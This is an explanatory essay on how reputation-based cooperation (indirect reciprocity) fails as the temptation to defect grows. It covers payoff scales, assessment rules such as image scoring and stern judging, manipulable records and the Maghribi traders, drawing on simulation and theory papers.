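# How Bad Reputations Spread and Cooperation Collapses When Defection Is Tempting

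## Cooperation, temptation and reputation: the basic ideas

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have a record of helping others. Unlike direct reciprocity, in which two people trade favours over repeated meetings, it allows the reward for a good deed to come from someone who had no part in it, so it can work even between people who will never meet again. It depends on people learning about each other's reputations, and it can break down. If the gain from defecting is large enough, cooperators may stop helping one after another while more of them get bad reputations. It is much less clear whether the bad reputations cause the breakdown or merely accompany it.

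The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western Muslim Mediterranean, faced this problem in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could save himself a voyage by having another trader sell his goods in Palermo. As Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) explain in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, that agent could then report a lower price than he had received and pocket the difference. According to Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, the prospect of losing future business with the whole community deterred agents from cheating. Greif's example is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. After word spread that Abūn had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off their dealings with him. He complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success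 in maintaining his network of partners afterwards.

Historians disagree about how typical this was. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Maghribis made considerable use of Jewish and Muslim courts, and that there is no example of a coalition of traders punishing cheats together. Greif replies that courts and reputation coexisted, and that reputation was the main thing that kept distant agents honest. Either way, Abūn's letters show that a trader could lose partners over a report that most of them could not check.

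### The two games

Most research on the subject starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S, but both players get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) gives a version in which each player gets 3 euros if both cooperate and 1 euro if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 euros and the cooperator gets nothing.

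Many researchers add the condition 2R > T + S. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that this condition ensures that mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest combined earnings. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

Models of reputation mostly use a simpler game, the donation game. A donor may incur a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose two players each decide whether to donate to the other. If both donate, each gains b − c. If only one donates, the donor loses c and the other player gains b. If neither donates, both get zero. So the donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

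### One scale for temptation

Researchers measure temptation in several ways, and the same number can stand for quite different incentives. The scale used from here on is

g = (T − R)/(R − P).

The top of the fraction is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator. The bottom is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. When g = 1, these two gains are equal. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) describes any prisoner's dilemma in this way, and *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) uses the same quantity under the name D<sub>g</sub>′. Changing the currency or adding the same amount to every payoff does not change g.

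In the donation game, T − R = c and R − P = b − c, so g = c/(b − c), or equivalently b/c = 1 + 1/g. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, ran simulations with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.47 and S = −0.47. These values give g = 0.47 and b/c of about 3.1, so the benefit of help is roughly three times its cost to the helper. When the benefit is eleven times the cost, g is only 0.1, and g grows without limit as the benefit shrinks towards the cost.

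Studies of human subjects often use two other measures of temptation. Gächter and colleagues use (T − R)/T, which equals c/b in the donation game, and also discuss "greed", (T − R)/(T − S). The same donation game, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, has a temptation of 0.50 on the g scale, 0.33 on the c/b measure and 0.25 on the greed index.

Here b always means the benefit, but papers about cooperation on a lattice (a grid on which each player meets only its neighbours) usually use it for temptation. In the classic lattice game of Nowak and May, which *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) restates, T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0, so g = b − 1. Zhao and colleagues write T = 1 + b, and their b equals g. A value of b = 1.5 therefore means g = 0.5 in Nowak and May's game, but g = 2 in a donation game with a cost of 1.

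The same conversion works for three other papers. *Gossip Agents* (2026) examines reputation in changing networks, *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2025) models overlapping groups, and *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) extends Nowak and May's simulations.

| Study | T, R, P, S | g | b/c, if a donation game |
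|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, ordinary pairs | 1.2, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, one setting | 1.47, 1, 0, −0.47 | 0.47 | 3.1 |
| Segovia-Martin, one setting | 1.67, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | not a donation game |
| *Gossip Agents* | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Milinski, example in euros | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | not a donation game |

Games with equal g can differ in other ways. A player may defect out of greed, which g measures, or for fear of being the only one to cooperate, which l = (P − S)/(R − P) measures. In the donation game l always equals g. In Milinski's example it is half of g, and in Nowak and May's game it is zero, because a player who meets a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. Comparisons of g across these games are therefore rough. The reason g is high also matters, since a large T and a small gain from mutual cooperation both raise it. In one-shot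 experiments, Gächter and colleagues consistently found that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation gained them more, but temptation had a clear effect only when participants played several games with different payoffs.

### How a reputation forms and what it does

Milinski describes a reputation as a score that group members update when they see someone interact or hear gossip about the interaction. In the basic case, A sees B help C, and later A helps B. By helping, B gives up c now and receives a benefit b later from people other than C. If B refuses, B keeps c but risks missing b for as long as the bad reputation lasts.

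Observers need an assessment rule to turn what they saw into a new reputation for the donor. In its general form, described in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a rule takes the donor's old reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action, and gives the probability that the donor now counts as good. The simplest rules use only the action, so helping is good and refusing is bad. Others also use the recipient's reputation, which lets observers excuse a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation, called a justified refusal.

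Members also need a rule for acting on reputations. A discriminator helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) treats discriminators as standard in these models, where they typically compete with members who always help and members who never do. Because of discriminators, members with a good reputation receive more help than those with a bad one, even if the bad reputation is undeserved.

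Under public assessment, everybody knows and agrees on each member's reputation. Under private assessment, each observer holds a separate opinion, so the same trader can be considered good in Jerusalem and bad in Sicily. Du and colleagues model the private case by giving every pair of neighbours two numbers between 0 and 100, one for each member's opinion of the other. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, use "private" differently, to mean an encounter that few people witness. Theirs is a model of public assessment, because everyone in it still agrees on who is good and who is bad.

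Ohtsuki and colleagues tested 16 ways of acting in combination with 256 ways of judging, to see whether a population that had settled on one behaviour could resist a few newcomers who did something else. Cooperative behaviour could resist them only under particular assessment rules, and only when the benefit was large enough relative to the cost and to the chance of being seen. Unconditional defection could resist them under all 256, because where nobody helps anybody, a good name earns nothing, and anyone who helps others to earn one loses c. A group that cooperates through reputation could therefore always get stuck in full defection instead. Bistability means that the same conditions can lead to either state, depending on the start and on chance. Zhao and colleagues saw this at g = 0.47, where some runs ended in complete defection and others with about 80% of agents cooperating, although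 only the random starting conditions differed.

### How strategies spread, and why clusters survive

A group can move from one state to the other only if its members change their behaviour, which in many models they do by imitation. In Segovia-Martin's model, each player copies the neighbour who earned most, provided that neighbour earned strictly more than the player did. Du and colleagues instead make copying probabilistic, using the Fermi rule. The chance of copying another player is 1/(1 + exp((own payoff − other's payoff)/K)), where K is the amount of noise. Equal payoffs give a chance of one half, and at their setting of K = 0.01 even a small difference makes the outcome nearly certain. Imitation in their model also depends on reputation, because each player considers copying only the neighbour it rates most highly.

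The agents of Zhao and colleagues learn from their own payoffs and never copy others. Each agent keeps running estimates of the payoffs from cooperating and defecting for every possible number of cooperators around it, and adjusts them a little after each round. It then picks the action with the higher estimate, except that 1% of the time it acts at random. Under pure imitation, cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator has gone, because nobody is left to copy, so some modellers add random mutations. Agents that learn keep trying cooperation because they sometimes act at random. Near the critical temptation, Zhao and colleagues saw cooperation fall almost to nothing and then recover, after about 100,000 steps.

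When players imitate successful neighbours, cooperators can survive among defectors without reputations if they stand close together, because they then collect most of their payoffs from one another. Segovia-Martin works through a three-by-three block of cooperators on a grid where everyone plays eight neighbours and R = 1, S = P = 0. The cooperator in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, while one in the middle of a side earns 5 and one at a corner earns 3. The highest-earning defector outside touches three cooperators and earns 3T. While 3T is below 5, that defector sees a cooperator earning more and switches, so the block grows. Once 3T reaches 5, the block stops growing, but it holds until 3T exceeds 8, because every cooperator on its edge also borders the centre and copies the cooperator earning 8 there instead of the defector earning 3T. Above 8, cooperators on the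 edge start to defect. In terms of g, an isolated block grows below 2/3, stays the same size from 2/3 to 5/3, and shrinks above 5/3.

### Cause, accelerator or record

Clusters can also collapse without reputation. In Segovia-Martin's simulations, which start from a random mix of cooperators and defectors, cooperators made up about 43% of the grid at g = 0.60 and about 0.02% at g = 0.67, with only temptation and imitation at work. So if bad reputations spread while a group falls apart, that does not show that they caused the collapse. There are three roles they might have played.

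To tell these apart, imagine two groups with the same payoffs and the same starting mix. Members of one group hear reports of bad conduct, while members of the other know only what they have experienced directly. The spread of bad reputations is a **cause** of collapse if cooperation fails only in the group with reports. It is an **accelerator** if cooperation fails in both groups, but sooner in the one with reports. It is only a **record** if cooperation fails at the same pace in both, because reputations are then falling as members defect, without affecting the collapse. If cooperation survives only in the group with reports, bad reputation is containing defection, as Greif believes it did among the Maghribis.

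Few studies make exactly this comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that average reputation rose and fell almost exactly as cooperation did. Reputation here looks like a record of behaviour, and it partly is, because every act of cooperation in their model raises the agent's score and every defection lowers it. But low scores also affect behaviour, because agents whose neighbours have poor reputations attend mostly to their own payoffs, while agents with well-reputed neighbours give weight to what the neighbourhood earns. Comparing the two curves cannot separate these effects. Setting the maximum reputation to zero removes reputation from the model, but it removes good reputations along with bad ones, so it tests the whole system rather than the spread of bad reports. The model of Du and colleagues comes closer to the comparison needed, because it has a setting that shifts weight from a player's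 own experience of a neighbour to the opinions of their mutual neighbours.

When temptation is at a level that makes the system bistable, identical settings sometimes lead to cooperation and sometimes to defection. If one group with gossip collapses and one without it survives, that is very weak evidence that gossip caused the collapse. Testing for an effect requires comparing many runs or many groups, and "cause" then means that spreading bad reputation makes collapse more frequent.

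## How much temptation a reputation system can withstand

Suppose that all the members of a group are discriminators with good reputations, and that whenever two of them meet, each decides whether to help the other. Everybody helps, so each member gains b − c per meeting. A lone defector in this group never pays c. If partners recognise the defector with probability q, and help when they do not, the defector earns b(1 − q) per meeting on average. Defecting therefore pays less than cooperating when

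b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

Because b/c = 1 + 1/g, the same condition can be written as q > g/(1 + g). When g = 1, for example, partners have to recognise the defector more than half the time.

When a share x of the group defects, the threshold rises to q > c/[(1 − x)b + xc]. Discriminators meet fewer people who help them, and they lose c whenever they fail to recognise a defector. Defectors also find fewer people to exploit, but their payoff falls by less.

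| g | b/c | q must exceed, with a single defector | q must exceed, with a quarter of the group defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

At g = 0.5 and q = 0.4, defectors earn less than discriminators while they are few, but more once they make up over a quarter of the group, so the system is bistable. In a group of 100, discriminators could outcompete 10 defectors but not 30.

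Since g/(1 + g) is always below 1, perfect recognition would make defection unprofitable at any temptation. This result generously assumes that discriminators never mistake each other for defectors. If they wrongly refused a share e of good members, q would have to exceed e + (1 − e)c/b, so with e = 10% the threshold at g = 1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. The result also assumes that refusing a defector doesn't harm the refuser's own reputation, and that defectors behave the same way in every meeting rather than waiting until more is at stake.

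The calculation also treats q as constant, although nobody can recognise a defector before the first offence. If the whole group learns of that offence at once, a defector who has n meetings gets help only in the first. The average q is then 1 − 1/n, and a defector does worse than a cooperator when n exceeds 1 + g. At g = 4, each member needs at least six meetings for reputation to deter defection, even if news travels instantly.

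### Errors in judging and acting

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* replaces the single number q with separate error rates. It models a very large population playing the donation game under public assessment. Helping is worthwhile if the resulting increase in the chance of a good reputation, multiplied by Δv, exceeds c. Here Δv is the extra future payoff a member can expect from having a good reputation instead of a bad one.

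Δv is easiest to work out when a reputation depends only on the donor's latest act and on the recipient's reputation. Two well-known assessment rules work this way. Under simple standing, a donor gets a bad reputation only for refusing someone good. Under stern judging, a donor also gets one for helping someone bad. With either rule, a good reputation brings on average one extra benefit b before the donor's next act replaces it, so Δv = b. Cooperation is then stable if

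(1 − 2μ)(1 − μ<sub>e</sub>)(1 − ε) > c/b.

Here μ is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, μ<sub>e</sub> is the chance that a member who means to help fails to, and ε is the chance that a refusal passes for help. The left-hand side takes the place of q. If all three error rates are 5%, it equals 0.81, and cooperation is stable up to a g of about 4.3. If they are all 10%, it equals 0.65, and the limit falls to about 1.8. Fairly small errors can therefore make cooperation unstable when temptation is high.

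How members regain a good reputation also affects how much temptation cooperation can withstand. Some rules let a bad member regain a good reputation while refusing to help someone good. A member who loses a good reputation then misses out on help worth b but saves c by refusing, so even without errors cooperation requires b − c > c, or g < 1. Rules that make bad reputations last longer raise Δv. In the paper's calculations, the most robust of the eight leading rules was "staying", under which a donor's reputation does not change when the recipient is bad.

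These results apply to a population in which most members act one way and a few try another. They leave out the important case in which several kinds of defector arrive together.

### Records that show only a member's own acts

To apply simple standing or stern judging, observers need to know whether the recipient deserved help. That depends on how the recipient treated somebody else, on whether that person deserved help, and so on. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, asked how much cooperation is possible without this information. In their model, each member carries a count of past defections, and two members who meet see only each other's counts. They cooperate if both counts are below a limit K, and otherwise both defect. Cooperation is occasionally recorded as defection, and a member whose count reaches K has a bad record for life. New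 members with clean records replace those who leave.

Such a record cannot show whether a defection was a justified refusal to cooperate with a bad partner. Let F be the future payoff that a member loses by having one more defection on record, in units where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. F is the same whoever the partner was. A member will cooperate with a good partner only if F is larger than g, the gain from cheating, and will refuse a bad partner only if F is smaller than l, the loss from being the only one to cooperate. Both conditions can hold only if g < l.

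Under this condition, which economists call strategic complementarity, a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less dangerous when others join in. In the donation game, helping costs c whatever the partner does, so g always equals l and the condition fails at every level of temptation. Members could still be exactly indifferent between helping and refusing, as they are under image scoring (the rule that helping is good and refusing is bad), but this is a weakness because they then have no positive reason to discriminate.

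The exact condition is stricter, because F depends on how close a member is to the limit and on the share of cooperators in the population, μ<sub>C</sub>. When lives are long and errors rare, one mark costs a member with a clean record about μ<sub>C</sub>, so newcomers resist cheating only if μ<sub>C</sub> > g. A member one mark short of a bad record expects μ<sub>C</sub>/(1 − μ<sub>C</sub>) more cooperative meetings before running into a defector. If that is worth more than l, the member will help the defector to protect the record. Cooperators' share of the population must therefore lie between g and l/(1 + l), which is possible only if

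g < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, at most 71% of members can be cooperators, so at most about half of all pairs consist of two cooperators. If g is 1 or more, no value of l is high enough. Milinski's game in euros, with g = 1 and l = 0.5, falls well short of the requirement.

Clark and colleagues also show that bad records can reduce cooperation on their own. In one example with K = 2, a population settles at 98.6% cooperators if everybody starts with a clean record, but at 64.7% if everybody starts with a bad one. Everybody follows the same rule throughout, so the difference comes entirely from their records. Cooperators have to defect against people with bad records, and each defection moves them closer to a bad record themselves.

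More elaborate rules help somewhat. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) let members use the order of a partner's past acts as well as their number. Nearly everyone can then cooperate if g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². When g is 1 or more, this works only if some members help even known defectors for part of their lives, which slows the spread of bad records. But if g ≥ l, universal defection is still the only outcome in which everyone has a positive reason to stick to the rule.

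The limit disappears if a record also shows what the partner did in each meeting. Others can then tell cheating from a justified refusal to cooperate, and cooperation is possible in any prisoner's dilemma, provided that lives are long and errors are rare. An option to walk away can have the same effect, because leaving a bad partner looks different from cheating a good one. When merchants stopped dealing with Abūn ben Sadaqa, for example, nobody could have mistaken that for embezzlement.

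### Records that members can erase or pad

The results so far assume that members cannot alter their records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies what happens when they can delete entries or add false ones, as firms do when they persuade customers to remove bad reviews or write good ones. Pei proves that members who expect to stay for a very long time will then almost never cooperate.

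Take a seller who can delete reviews. This seller can always go on showing today's record, so the seller's prospects never get worse. Honest dealing is worthwhile only when it improves them by enough to cover its cost. Since prospects have a ceiling, that can happen only a limited number of times, which is a negligible part of a long career. A seller who can add reviews could show tomorrow's record today, so here prospects never improve, and the seller is honest only for fear of losing ground. But if reviews are noisy, honest dealing sometimes costs the seller ground as well. After enough bad luck there is little left to lose. (If reviews were perfectly accurate, padding would do no harm, because the seller could not remove the one entry that proves cheating.)

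Members with careers of moderate length can sustain some cooperation, but the payoffs required depend on how they can manipulate the record. If they can add entries, cooperation requires g < l, as it does with honest records. If they can erase entries, it requires g > l. In the donation game, g = l, so neither case supports cooperation, at least among equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs.

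### Golden opportunities

Even when records are accurate, defectors may succeed by choosing when to defect. Albert and Rusch (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation*, define a golden opportunity as a meeting in which a member with a good reputation gains from defecting, after allowing for later losses, even if everybody else is a discriminator. A member's last meeting is always a golden opportunity. If members know which meeting is their last, defecting in it earns more and spreads. Once everybody defects in the last meeting, a good reputation is worthless in the meeting before it, and cooperation unravels backward from the end.

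Because people rarely know when their last meeting will be, Albert and Rusch built a model in which members play two games that they cannot tell apart. The payoffs are T = 15, R = 12, P = 6 and S = 1, so g = 0.5. A member who defects once against a good partner has a bad reputation for life. In about a third of games, all four payoffs are quadrupled at random. This leaves g unchanged, but it makes the gain from defecting now larger relative to the payoffs of an average future game.

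The breakdown happens in waves, which can be followed using these payoffs:

1. At first nearly everyone is a discriminator. Defecting in a first game with ordinary stakes gains 3 and forfeits cooperation in the second game, worth 11.94 on average. Members who always defect therefore do badly.
2. Opportunists appear, who act like discriminators until the stakes are high and then defect. That gains them 12. In the first game this just covers the expected loss of 11.94, and in the second there is nothing to lose. They earn more than the discriminators and replace them.
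3. Always defecting now pays. It still gains 3 in a first game with ordinary stakes, but the second game would have brought cooperation only if its stakes were also ordinary and the partner still had a good reputation. The expected loss has fallen to 2.69, so members who always defect replace the opportunists.

Albert and Rusch ran 100 simulations of each case. The 4,000 discriminators withstood 1,000 members who always defected, but when the researchers added 1,000 opportunists, cooperation collapsed in the order described above.

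Longer lives do not necessarily prevent this. In another simulation, members played ten games with g = 2.3, and a random factor multiplied the payoffs in each game. The opportunists began by defecting only when the factor was at least seven, or about one game in 49. Those who settled for a slightly lower factor defected before the others, so the average threshold fell over the generations until hardly anyone cooperated. Albert and Rusch stress that the results depend heavily on the numbers chosen, and they offer no general theory of when the waves start. Still, their examples show that a system that withstands plain defectors can fail, at the same g, against opportunists who wait for a high payoff.

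One way to stop the waves would be to excuse defection when the stakes are high, so that it did not affect ordinary games. Albert and Rusch doubt that people judge each other this way, since a large gain is not usually an excuse for cheating. Their remedy is to let children inherit their parents' reputations. An opportunist can still cheat once, but its descendants, who would have done the same, start with bad reputations and find nobody to exploit. With this change, discriminators prevailed in both simulations. In theory, it works even if each member plays only one game.

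If a discriminator makes one mistake, or observers misjudge one, its innocent children inherit the bad reputation. Under the unforgiving rule, only another error can clear the family's name. When errors were rare, this lowered cooperation only slightly. Albert and Rusch suggest that descendants could earn back a good name by cooperating a few times, but they did not test this. They also concede that the evidence for inherited reputation among real people is mostly anecdotal.

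### Contagion without reputations

Small groups can sometimes manage without reputations. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only their own experience. Everyone cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone forever. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain, news of a defection spreads through further defections. One cheat creates a second defector, the two of them can create two more, and eventually nobody cooperates. The prospect of this collapse deters people from defecting first. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that such "contagious" punishments can work without extreme patience and can survive a small amount of noise.

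The threat works only if the collapse reaches the original cheat soon enough to matter. The number of defectors can at most double in each round, so it takes at least seven rounds to reach everyone in a group of 100 and at least 20 in a group of a million. If members have a 90% chance of staying on from one round to the next, a cheat has a 48% chance of still being there after seven rounds, but only a 12% chance after 20. Clark and colleagues note that the threat cannot sustain cooperation when the population is large relative to its members' patience, since a cheat can then expect to be gone before the consequences arrive. A few people who defect regardless of the consequences also defeat the scheme, because they set off the collapse themselves.

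Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, adapted contagion to large populations by letting partners see each other's past results. In their model, a joint project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails otherwise. The record shows that a project failed but not whose fault it was. After each failure, a cooperator has some chance of becoming a permanent defector, with whom nobody cooperates again. Fudenberg and Wolitzky proved that no rule does better than this one, as long as partners never pass up a chance to cooperate that would suit them both. Even so, cheating fails to pay only if cooperators' share of the population exceeds g, so cooperation is impossible when g is 1 or more. When g is below 1, cooperation also requires

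p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)².

As temptation (g) rises, cooperation in this model declines and then collapses abruptly. The model's formula implies that when honest projects succeed 90% of the time, at most 97% of members can be cooperators at g = 0.2, and 83% at g = 0.5. This maximum is about 76% just below g = 0.52, and above that threshold it drops to zero. Payoffs also fall faster with temptation than they do between two people who always work together. A fixed pair suffers only from its own failures, whereas in a community every project with a defector fails, and some of the cooperators who meet a defector become defectors themselves.

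## How refusing to help a person with a bad name can spoil one's own

A discriminator helps keep defectors in check by refusing to help them, but an onlooker who knows nothing about the defector sees only a refusal. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced image scoring, a rule under which such a refusal lowers the discriminator's reputation just as cheating would. Each member's score starts at zero, rises by one when the member helps and falls by one when the member refuses, whoever the recipient is. Each member helps only recipients whose score is at least the member's own threshold, k.

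Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with a benefit ten times the cost (g = 0.11). They paired players at random 125 times per generation, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations every player had k = 0, so cooperation had taken over. Cooperation did not last when they added occasional mutations. Discriminators replaced defectors, but players who helped everybody then became more common by chance, since both earn the same when there is nobody to refuse. Defectors returned to exploit the players who helped everybody, and the cycle repeated.

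### One defection, five bad names

Suppose now that a member has a bad name if their latest act was a refusal, and a good name otherwise. A, B, C, D and E are all discriminators with good names. A gives in to temptation once, and the next few meetings happen in an unlucky order:

1. A refuses E, who is good. A now has a bad name. (One bad name.)
2. B meets A and refuses. (Two.)
3. C meets B and refuses. (Three.)
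4. D meets C and refuses. (Four.)
5. E meets D and refuses. (Five.)

Only A refused to help someone with a good name, yet now nobody in the group will help anybody. Nobody can recover, because a discriminator regains a good name by helping someone who has one, and nobody has one now. If B had happened to meet C instead of A, B would have helped and kept a good name.

Nowak and Sigmund's equations give the average outcome in a large population where half the members act as donors in each round. If everybody starts with a good name, everybody's reputation is known, and a share y of members always defects, then the share with good names shrinks by a factor of 1 − y/2 per round. With 10% defectors, 60% of members still have good names after ten rounds. The other 40% are the defectors and the 30% of members who are discriminators and have only ever refused people with bad names. With 30% defectors,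 20% of members still have good names after ten rounds. The number of defectors stays fixed throughout, so the spread of bad names causes discriminators to stop helping each other.

Discriminators get fewer undeserved bad names when they know fewer reputations. If they know only a fraction q of reputations and help everyone whose reputation they don't know, the share of good names levels off. With 10% defectors, it settles at 82% when q = 0.5 and at 47% when q = 0.9. But under image scoring q also has to exceed c/b, or defecting becomes the better strategy, so the information that deters defectors also gives discriminators bad names they don't deserve.

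### The scoring dilemma

B could have protected a good name by helping A, but would have lost c and rewarded a defector. Under image scoring, as with the simple records that Clark and colleagues studied, a refusal damages the refuser's name equally whoever the recipient is. So if a good name is valuable enough to make members help each other, it will also make them help defectors.

Members who help everybody therefore do at least as well as discriminators, so the share of discriminators drifts at random. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can keep defectors out only while discriminators make up more than c/(bq) of the population, if members play many rounds. When everybody's reputation is known, this minimum is g/(1 + g), or 17% at g = 0.2, 50% at g = 1 and 80% at g = 4. The share of discriminators therefore falls below the minimum more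 often when temptation is high, and each time it does, new defectors can start new chains of refusals.

Temptation matters less once a chain has started, because B, C, D and E refuse in response to a label, whatever the payoffs. If anything, low temptation gives B more reason to help A, since B then gives up little by helping compared with the value of a good name. B's help would stop the chain, but A's defection would go unpunished.

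### Rules that excuse a refusal

The usual remedy is to take the recipient's reputation into account. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched thousands of combinations of strategies and assessment rules and found eight that kept cooperation high and stable in the donation game, now known as the leading eight, or L1 to L8. The table compares them with image scoring and with shunning, a stricter rule that *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) includes among its four standard rules. "No change" means that donors keep their reputation, and "reversed" means that it switches from good to bad or from bad to good.

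| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Standing (L1) | good | bad | good | no change |
| Consistent standing (L2) | good | bad | reversed | no change |
| Simple standing (L3) | good | bad | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | no change | good |
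| L5 | good | bad | reversed | good |
| Stern judging (L6) | good | bad | bad | good |
| Staying (L7) | good | bad | no change | no change |
| Judging (L8) | good | bad | bad | no change |

Under all of the leading eight, a good member who refuses a bad one stays good. Under simple standing, A refuses E and gets a bad name, as before. B refuses A but keeps a good name, so C helps B, D helps C and E helps D. A's is the only bad name after every step, and A can clear it by helping anyone good. Stern judging gives the same result.

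The two rules differ if B helps A. Under simple standing, B stays good, so only A has a bad name. Under stern judging, B gets a bad name too, and C then refuses to help B without penalty. Stern judging therefore deters members from helping defectors, but it adds another bad name whenever somebody helps one.

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) tested whether this severity is an advantage. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own assessment rule. When two tribes came into conflict, the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging became the dominant rule however the researchers modelled the conflicts. When they compared rules one at a time, image scoring did considerably worse than standing, simple standing or stern judging.

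These excuses work only if observers know that A had a bad name when B refused. An observer who still thinks well of A will think badly of B, and the chain can start again. Refusals also cause more harm in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found 128 assessment rules that support stable cooperation in a group project. Under all of them, members contribute if everyone in the group is good but stop if even one is bad. If 10% of people have bad names, a member with four randomly chosen partners would find all four good only 66% of the time.

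### When judgement matches conduct

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, looked for what successful rules have in common. They evaluated all 1,048,576 pairings of 16 strategies with 65,536 assessment rules, which could use both players' reputations and actions. They tested these pairings in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts (where it is best to do whatever the other player does) and snowdrift games (where it is best to cooperate with a defector).

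A group of 1,024 pairings, clearly separated from the rest, combined high cooperation with high stability. In all of them, good members help the good and refuse the bad, and observers approve of exactly those who act as the strategy requires. Peña and colleagues call such pairings consistent. The pairing of discriminators with image scoring is not consistent, because discriminators are supposed to refuse bad members but get a bad name when they do.

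Of the leading eight, only consistent standing and stern judging are consistent in this sense. With public reputations and very rare errors, all eight are still stable in every prisoner's dilemma that Peña and colleagues considered, but the inconsistent ones can be unstable in the other games. In stag hunts, for example, unconditional cooperators can invade under L1, L3, L4 and L7, because good members can help bad ones without losing their good names.

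Members of the pairings that were stable in every game are also "contrite", meaning that while their own reputation is bad, they regain a good one by helping everyone, including others with bad names. Peña and colleagues also studied "petulant" members, who regain a good name by refusing everyone while their reputation is bad. The researchers compare this behaviour to honour cultures. Petulance can be stable in some prisoner's dilemmas, but not when 2R < T + P (equivalently, g > 1).

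### Can image scoring be rescued?

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the leading eight as the simplest rules that work robustly in classical models. But observers need more information to apply them than to apply image scoring, so some researchers have tried changing the interactions instead of the rule.

Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tested the effect of letting donors choose whom to help. He simulated groups of 100, with g = 1 and image scoring based on the latest act. When the program assigned recipients at random, members cooperated 52% of the time, and strategies rose and fell in cycles. When donors could search their group for somebody with a positive score, cooperation rose to 96%. Partner choice also raised cooperation under the standing rule from 85% to 96%, so that rule no longer had an advantage over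 image scoring.

Letting donors choose whom to help works here because donors who can find a recipient with a good name never have to refuse one with a bad name. Members with bad names lose help but can still recover by helping someone. In groups of four, where there is little choice, cooperation fell to 71%. The result also depends on onlookers not treating it as a refusal when a donor passes someone over. If they did, the dilemma would return.

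In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) kept random pairing but divided a large population into small neighbourhoods. Neighbours play local games using tit-for-tat, which means each copies what the other did in their latest local game. Strangers play global games, in which they know only each other's public reputation and act as discriminators. Observers apply image scoring to both kinds of game.

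A member who always helps is at a disadvantage locally, because its neighbours do not always help in return. When the neighbours do help, their reputations also improve, so strangers help them more. A member who always defects soon ends all cooperation with its neighbours, so neither side gains anything locally, and the neighbours do better among strangers. Neither kind of newcomer can therefore invade if the mix of local and global games is right. The paper's formulas put the right share of local games between about 42% and 54% when each member has one neighbour, g = 0.5 and error rates are 10%. At these error rates, no share works once g reaches about 2.6. A workable share is also harder to find in larger neighbourhoods.

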